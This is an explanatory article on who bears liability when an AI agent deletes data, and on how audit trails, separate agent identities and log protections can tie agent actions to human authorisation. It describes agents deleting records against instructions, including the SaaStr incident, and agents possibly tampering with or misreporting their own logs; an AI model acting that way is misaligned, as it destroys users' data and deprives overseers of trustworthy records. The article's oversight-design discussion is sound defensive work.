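An agent makes it less clear who went outside the instructions, and liability could depend on whose machines it runs on. Suppose the firm told the agent to keep all client records, but it deleted some. If the vendor runs the agent as a hosted service, the clients could argue that the vendor, as data processor, broke the instructions of the firm, the data controller. If the firm runs the agent on its own server and the vendor supplied only the software, the deletion looks more like the firm's own act.

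### What contracts leave to the customer

Between businesses, the contract often matters more than either regulation. Software vendors commonly exclude liability for lost data and lost profits and cap any other liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. National law limits what a vendor can exclude.

A cap based on fees bears little relation to the damage an agent can do. If the firm pays $300 a month, a cap of 12 months' fees is $3,600. If reconstructing the client records costs $200,000, the vendor would pay less than 2 per cent of that, even if a court found it entirely at fault. Replit promised a refund after the SaaStr deletion, but a refund would not have covered the cost of a lost database.

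Gardhouse and colleagues cite the United States' 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy as evidence that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management to end users, and warn that this makes it less effective when users lack practical control. There is a case for limiting the vendor's liability, since a vendor that charges $300 a month can't insure every customer's archive, and the customer decides what the agent can access. But the vendor chooses the defaults and designs the approval request, and a low liability cap gives it little financial reason to improve them.

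The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers destroyed or corrupted data only for private individuals who don't use the data professionally. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs may therefore have a claim under the directive, but an accounting firm whose agent deletes its records does not.

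The firm's contract with the vendor doesn't bind the former clients, who never signed it. They can claim the full loss from the firm if it is liable, but the firm may recover only $3,600 from the vendor. Before giving the agent deletion rights, the firm should check whether its insurance covers the difference. It should also make sure the contract entitles it to the agent's complete logs, because without them it may be unable to prove its case.

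### What the record must show

An audit trail is a protected record of who or what took which action, when, and on whose authority. NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 Security and Privacy Controls* is the standard catalogue of security controls for United States government systems. Its control *AU-3 Content of Audit Records* requires each record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it.

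Those six items describe the action itself well, but they don't expressly include the original request or the approval. For an agent, both are necessary to assign responsibility. A useful record of the firm's deletion would look like this:

| What the trail must hold | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | `files-agent-01`, with the versions of its model and harness |
| The person it acted for | `j.moore`, system administrator |
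| The request | "Free up space, but keep all client records" |
| The approval | Approved by `j.moore` at 03:12, with the exact text she saw |
| The exact action | `rm -r /srv/old_clients`, run on server `fs2` at 03:13, completed |

The administrator's request shows that she had ruled out what the agent did. The text she approved shows whether she could have noticed. If it described the folder as temporary files, most of the blame is not hers. Comparing that text with the exact command shows whether the harness ran what she agreed to.

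When an agent runs a command without human approval, the audit trail should record the rule or classifier decision that allowed it. The trail should also show who set the rule, or that it was the vendor's default, so that an investigator can tell who decided the command didn't need approval.

NIST's catalogue also addresses non-repudiation, which means having strong enough evidence that someone can't plausibly deny taking an action. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 LOW* shows that this control covers a "process acting on behalf of an individual" as well as the individual. So in principle it already applies to an agent, but it doesn't specify how to connect each of the agent's commands to a particular human decision.

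In NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to bind an agent's actions to human authorisation, and how to make agents log their actions and intent so that any tampering can be detected. Since a model's explanation of its actions may be wrong, the log should label any statement of intent as the agent's own account.

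### When the agent uses a person's account

If the agent deletes a folder while using the administrator's account, the log records the deletion under her username, `j.moore`. The entry includes the time and the command, but it can't show whether she typed the command, approved it or didn't know about it. Researchers had the same problem on Harvard's cluster.

When an agent and an administrator share an account, anyone who reads only the log will blame the administrator for what the agent did. The firm's own records thus create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's actions. An administrator who deletes evidence of her own misconduct can also say that the agent did it, and the firm can't prove otherwise. The log is therefore weak evidence against either of them.

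Sharing an account with an administrator also makes the agent harder to limit. The firm can't give the agent fewer rights than the administrator, even though NIST's least-privilege control applies to programs acting for users as well as to users. If the agent starts deleting files, disabling the account also locks out the administrator, who is the person most likely to fix the damage.

NIST recommends instead giving the agent a separate identity linked to its user, and Booth and colleagues propose building on existing standards to do this. SPIFFE can give a running program a cryptographic identity that other systems can check. SCIM can create, update and revoke identities across many systems. OAuth issues tokens that grant limited access, and one of its extensions lets a token identify both the user and the program acting for that user. The server could then record that `files-agent-01` deleted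 the folder on behalf of `j.moore`.

The link between an agent's action and the person who requested it has to be specific. If the firm connects the agent to `j.moore` when it installs the software and never changes the setting, `j.moore` will appear in the log even when a colleague gave the instruction. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegated authority and how to connect human and agent identities when a person has to approve an action. One reasonable answer would be to issue a new token for each task that identifies the person who requested the task and expires when the task ends.

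### Keeping the agent out of its own record

Under NIST's control on separation of duties, the people who manage access should not also manage the audit functions. By the same rule, neither the agent nor the administrator who sets its permissions should control the firm's log. Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9*, guidance on a similar rule for American defence contractors, gives the example of a junior administrator who looks after some of a company's systems but may not read, delete or change its audit logs. An agent could have the same restrictions.

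Other controls in NIST's catalogue strengthen this. An organisation can copy its logs to a separate system or store them on write-once media. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* describes a rule that two authorised people must approve moving or deleting the records an organisation chooses to protect. The approvers must be people, so two copies of an agent would not satisfy the rule.

The firm also needs to decide what happens when logging fails. NIST's options range from alerting staff to shutting down the system. Shutting down a whole file server because its log is full might do more harm than good, but stopping only the agent would be much less disruptive. A harness could block the agent's changes until it had confirmed that the log server was recording, but people would then have to repair any fault that disabled the log server.

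Somebody also has to read the records. At the median rate Zheng and colleagues measured at Harvard, an agent running all day would issue about 5,000 commands, far too many for one person to check. One NIST control uses a separate system to analyse the full text of privileged commands, including their parameters. The parameters matter because `rm` may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. The firm could use such a system to flag every deletion of client records for a person to review the next morning, while a backup from the night before would still exist.

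NIST hasn't yet turned these controls into finished guidance for agents. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, has published a summary of the comments but has not yet developed a draft project description. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes adapting the catalogue to single agents and groups of agents. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The overlays project has so far released an annotated outline for predictive AI, but not for agents.

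The accounting firm can create a separate account for its agent without waiting for any of this. Ordinary operating systems have supported separate accounts for programs for decades, and most of the work is deciding which folders the new account may delete.
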